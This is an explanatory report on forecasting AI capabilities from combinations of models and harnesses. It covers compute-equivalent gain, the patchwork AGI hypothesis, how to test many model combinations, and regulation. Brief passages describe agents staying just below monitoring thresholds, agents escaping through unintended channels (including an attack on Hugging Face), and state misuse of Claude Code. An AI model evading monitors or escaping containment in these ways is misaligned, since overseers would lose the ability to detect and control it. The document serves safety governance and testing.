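AISI recommends publishing a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single number. Such curves would also let testers compare a team of models with its best member at the same budget. Separating the harness's contribution from the model's is harder, and AISI could not do it precisely in its cybersecurity work.

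### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters often track progress by the amount of computing that goes into training, so it would help to express the benefit of an add-on in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure for this called compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing *C* reaches a certain score with an add-on. If a model without the add-on would need *C*′ to reach the same score, then

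compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*

Both models should come from the same family, and their developers should have used the computing as efficiently as possible.

One of the paper's examples, Toolformer, is a combination in the strict sense. Its developers trained a language model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train (about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, against about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> for Toolformer's underlying model). Davidson and colleagues treat this ratio as a minimum because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 rather than just matching it. Learning to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

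However, Toolformer did not improve noticeably on translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was 1. The figure of 20 is also based on a comparison between models from two different families, which the paper describes as a weakness.

When no larger model has a suitable score, the researchers estimate *C*′ from a trend. In one case, training a checker on each step of a solution, instead of only on the final answer, raised a maths score by 8 points. Using 200 times as much computing for training had raised it by 20 points. If multiplying the computing by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the better checker improved the score as much as using 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8, times as much computing would have.

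Most of the add-ons in the study had a gain above 5, and some above 20. The researchers took all the results from papers by other people, who had reason to pick benchmarks on which their own methods did well. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has since measured the gain from changes to a model's design more directly, by training small versions of GPT-2 with and without those changes.

A later Epoch AI estimate, from August 2025, covers reasoning models such as o1. On a set of hard science questions, o1's training was equivalent to using about 9 times the computing of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Part of this gain came from longer reasoning, as one Claude model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it used extended thinking. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain.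 The estimates also cover changes to a single model, so forecasters can't use them to predict what a second model with different skills would add.

A forecaster can convert a gain into time. If the largest training runs use four times as much computing each year, a gain of 5 corresponds to log 5/log 4 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months of growth, and a gain of 20 to about 26 months. But gains from several add-ons can't simply be multiplied. Two add-ons with gains of 20 each would give 400 in theory, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the benefits diminish when both help with the same task. A single add-on also brings a result forward only once, so developers would have to keep finding new ones to speed up progress permanently.

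The ratio can't be calculated for new capabilities. A language model without web access can't browse the web, however much computing went into its training, so there is no *C*′ to put in the formula. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for several agent systems for this reason. The ratio is most useful when a combination does an existing task better. Forecasters need another way to anticipate tasks that none of the parts can do alone.

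### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general enough to count as AGI by itself. Most safety research assumes instead that some company will build AGI as a single system.

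The paper starts from the uneven abilities of present models, which can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. Developers add to this unevenness by giving agents different tools and harnesses. If agents can find and hire each other, one agent's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. In the paper's example, an orchestrator prepares a financial report by asking one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run the analysis. With enough such agents, the network could cover the whole range of human tasks. People might even fill some of the gaps, and the network would still count as general in a weaker sense if it set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

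The argument depends on low transaction costs, which are the costs of finding an agent, explaining the job and checking the result. Suppose a general agent charges $6 for a job with four parts, while specialists charge $1 per part but need three handovers. The specialists are cheaper only if each handover costs less than 67 cents. Tomašev and colleagues expect shared protocols such as MCP and Agent2Agent to lower these costs. The network will stay sparse and any patchwork AGI will arrive later if the costs stay high, but the network could grow faster than its safeguards if they fall close to zero.

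No single test would announce its arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve, across many different fields.
- The hardest task that the best group can complete gets harder quickly.
- New partnerships between agents produce new kinds of ability more often.
- Some agents form a stable group that exchanges a lot of information, which the paper calls an "intelligence core".

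The change might be gradual, or it might come suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator that uses skills the network already has.

They propose four layers of safeguards, in the hope that a failure in one will not coincide with failures in the others.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Agents trade in an enclosed environment; each has an identity tied to a legal owner; sudden surges of activity trigger a pause | Every useful connection to the outside world is also a possible way out |
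| Standards for each agent | Tests of resistance to manipulation; a reliable way to stop the agent | Strict containment may be impossible for a single agent |
| Monitoring | Software that looks for sudden jumps in a group's abilities; independent human overseers | Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold |
| Law and institutions | Liability for groups of agents; insurance; limits on concentrated power | Somebody could capture the central bodies that enforce the rules |

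Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate exchanges between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. They admit that many of the measures needed to do this do not exist yet. Market rules would also work only if agents traded where someone could enforce the rules, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a channel their developers never intended.

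One of several objections to the hypothesis is that the financial example is weaker evidence than it appears. Each agent in it has been given different tools, so none can write the report alone, but one agent with all the tools might. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, but the single agent still scored 34.9%.

Coordination also adds a lot of overhead at present. Across all tasks in the same study, teams did slightly worse on average than single agents, and teams helped less as the single agent improved. Imas and colleagues likewise place current AI teams well below the level at which a team could keep growing without losing efficiency. Tomašev and colleagues hope that copies of one model will coordinate more easily, but copies don't have the complementary skills a patchwork depends on.

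The most serious objection is that a single model may become general before any network of models does. Some of the paper's evidence for patchy abilities quickly became dated. It cites time horizons below three hours for most models on software tasks, while AISI's newer estimate for cybersecurity tasks is 14 hours, at a stricter success rate.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) offer a partial reply in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They trained a model on records of a harness that called a similar model many times and kept track of the results, and the trained model did much worse than the harness. They also prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, that a harness can compute some things that no network can compute in one pass through a fixed number of layers. For example, a harness can follow a long chain of links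 by looking up one link per call.

The limit on what a model can do in a single pass is a good reason to expect software to keep calling models repeatedly, but a weaker reason to expect a patchwork of specialised models. A reasoning model that writes out its intermediate steps also makes many passes, so the single-pass limit doesn't determine what it can do by itself. A harness can also call one model many times without needing specialists.

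The hypothesis seems most plausible where access, and not just skill, is divided among agents. One agent may be allowed to consult a hospital's records, another to operate a laboratory and a third to move money. Better training would not give a single model all these permissions, but a network of agents could combine them.

### Do forecasts based on single models mislead?

In a footnote to *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler predicts that timelines based on scaling up single models will be "dramatically wrong", because the timing depends on how quickly networks of coordinated specialists can emerge. He expects developers to update a specialised model in days, compared with months for a new general model, and thinks AI assistance could eventually cut some updates to hours. He attributes the limited results so far partly to coordination overhead.

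The Astra and AISI results support part of this, since they show that a forecast based on one harness and one budget can be badly wrong. But in both cases the hidden ability belonged to a single model, so better tests of single models would correct much of the error without involving any specialist models.

Drexler gives no date or size for the error, so his claim is too vague to test as it stands. One test would compare the best combination of different models with the best single model each year. Testers would give both the same total budget, a good harness and problems chosen in advance. They would then record how many months pass before a single model matches each of the combination's results.

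If that lead stayed at six months, forecasts based on single models would be six months late but otherwise accurate. If it grew from six months to 12 and then 24, Drexler would be right that forecasters were tracking the wrong thing. If it stayed level or shrank while coordination became much cheaper, that would refute him. Without the condition about coordination, he could always blame a poor result on costs that had yet to fall. Kim and colleagues' results are only modest evidence against him, because most of their teams were copies of one model.

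Forecasters can already publish separate forecasts for basic and advanced systems. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, used results from 17 models in its own simple harness (the software around a model) to forecast scores for fixing software. It made a second forecast using leaderboard results from teams that had worked harder to get the most out of each model. The gap between the two forecasts gives a rough idea of how much the harness matters, but not of how much different models add to each other.

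### 190 pairs and 1,140 triples

A safety tester can't wait years to see which combinations matter, and there are too many to test them all. With *n* components, the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 and the number of triples is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6. Twenty components give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and, in total, 1,048,555 groups of two or more. If each test cost $1,000, testing the pairs would cost $190,000 and testing the triples $1.14 million. Updating one of the twenty components would mean repeating 19 of the pair tests, and adding a twenty-first would create 20 new pairs and 190 new triples.

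Even if every pair of models passes a safety test, a combination of three may still be unsafe. In Hammond and colleagues' example, the planner, the molecule predictor and the synthesis tool could be harmless in pairs but dangerous when all three work together.

Testers can shorten the list by starting from the harm rather than the components. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, recommend asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. For a chemical weapon, a tester would list the stages of the project, note which components could help with each stage, and test the sets that cover all of them. In the biscuit assistant, the speech generator would drop out of almost every such list. Testers can also leave out components if someone has confirmed that they can't exchange anything.

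Software engineers use another method, testing several pairs at once. A system with five components contains ten pairs, so covering all 190 pairs takes at least 19 such systems, and a careful arrangement does it with 21. If one system behaves dangerously, the testers then examine its pairs separately. However, a third component could block or hide the danger that two others create together. The method is therefore useful as a first search, but it can't replace direct tests of the most worrying pairs.

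Testers can estimate how much they might be missing by trying a random sample of the remaining combinations. If they try 100 randomly chosen triples and find no problem, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all triples are dangerous by the same test. Around 30 of 1,140 triples could still be dangerous. Once a product is in use, its developer can also observe which combinations customers build, then test the common ones first.

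### Rules for models and rules for systems

Most current rules and company policies still focus on the model. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three ways this approach can fail. Users can give a model more computing power, build a better system around it, or connect it to something its developer never had, such as classified data. They cite Big Sleep as an example of a better system. Google DeepMind built it by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Claude Code in 2025.

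They answer the objection that the underlying model still sets the main limit on what a system can do. They don't dispute that testing models is still useful, but they want governments to add rules for systems, the companies that provide them, agents, and the cloud services that run them.

The EU's AI Act already separates models from finished systems. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The model's maker must give documentation to companies that integrate it. If the model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Duties for a finished system depend largely on its use, so software for screening job applicants faces stricter rules than a game.

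The Act presumes that a model belongs in this last group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text. Drexler's large model, with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, would need about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and exceed the threshold. Each of his hundred smaller models would need only about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, although together they would use as much computing as the large one. Although the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, the presumption would not apply to any of the hundred, whatever they could do as a group. Davidson and colleagues raise the same problem with any regime that monitors only large training runs.

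The EU's voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to testing whole systems. Under the code, makers of models with systemic risk should consider what software a model is likely to become part of and how much computing power will be available when people use it. Their evaluations should match the tools and harnesses they expect people to use, and testers should try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would. Makers should also monitor their models after release. The code gives a company good reason to test its language model with the search engine and code tools in its own product, but it is less help when a customer adds a specialised chemistry model a year later.

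Company policies contain similar commitments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best available harnesses, on versions of a model that rarely refuse. Under the 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to test models with suitable harnesses and other additions, so that the results reflect the systems people will probably build. Both policies depend on how well testers can guess what others will build, and the best available harness may change from one month to the next.

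Some testers therefore add a safety margin. METR (2024) suggested one to allow for later improvements to a model, including those made by outsiders who steal its weights. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a margin, according to Davidson and colleagues. A model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and crossed the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

The size of the margin is hard to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled after two changes of settings, so a margin of ten points would have been much too small. No margin helps if the missing part supplies an ability the model completely lacks. A text-only model scores zero on a task that requires reading a photograph, and that score doesn't show how well the model would do with a connector and a vision encoder. The tester has to attach them and run the test again.
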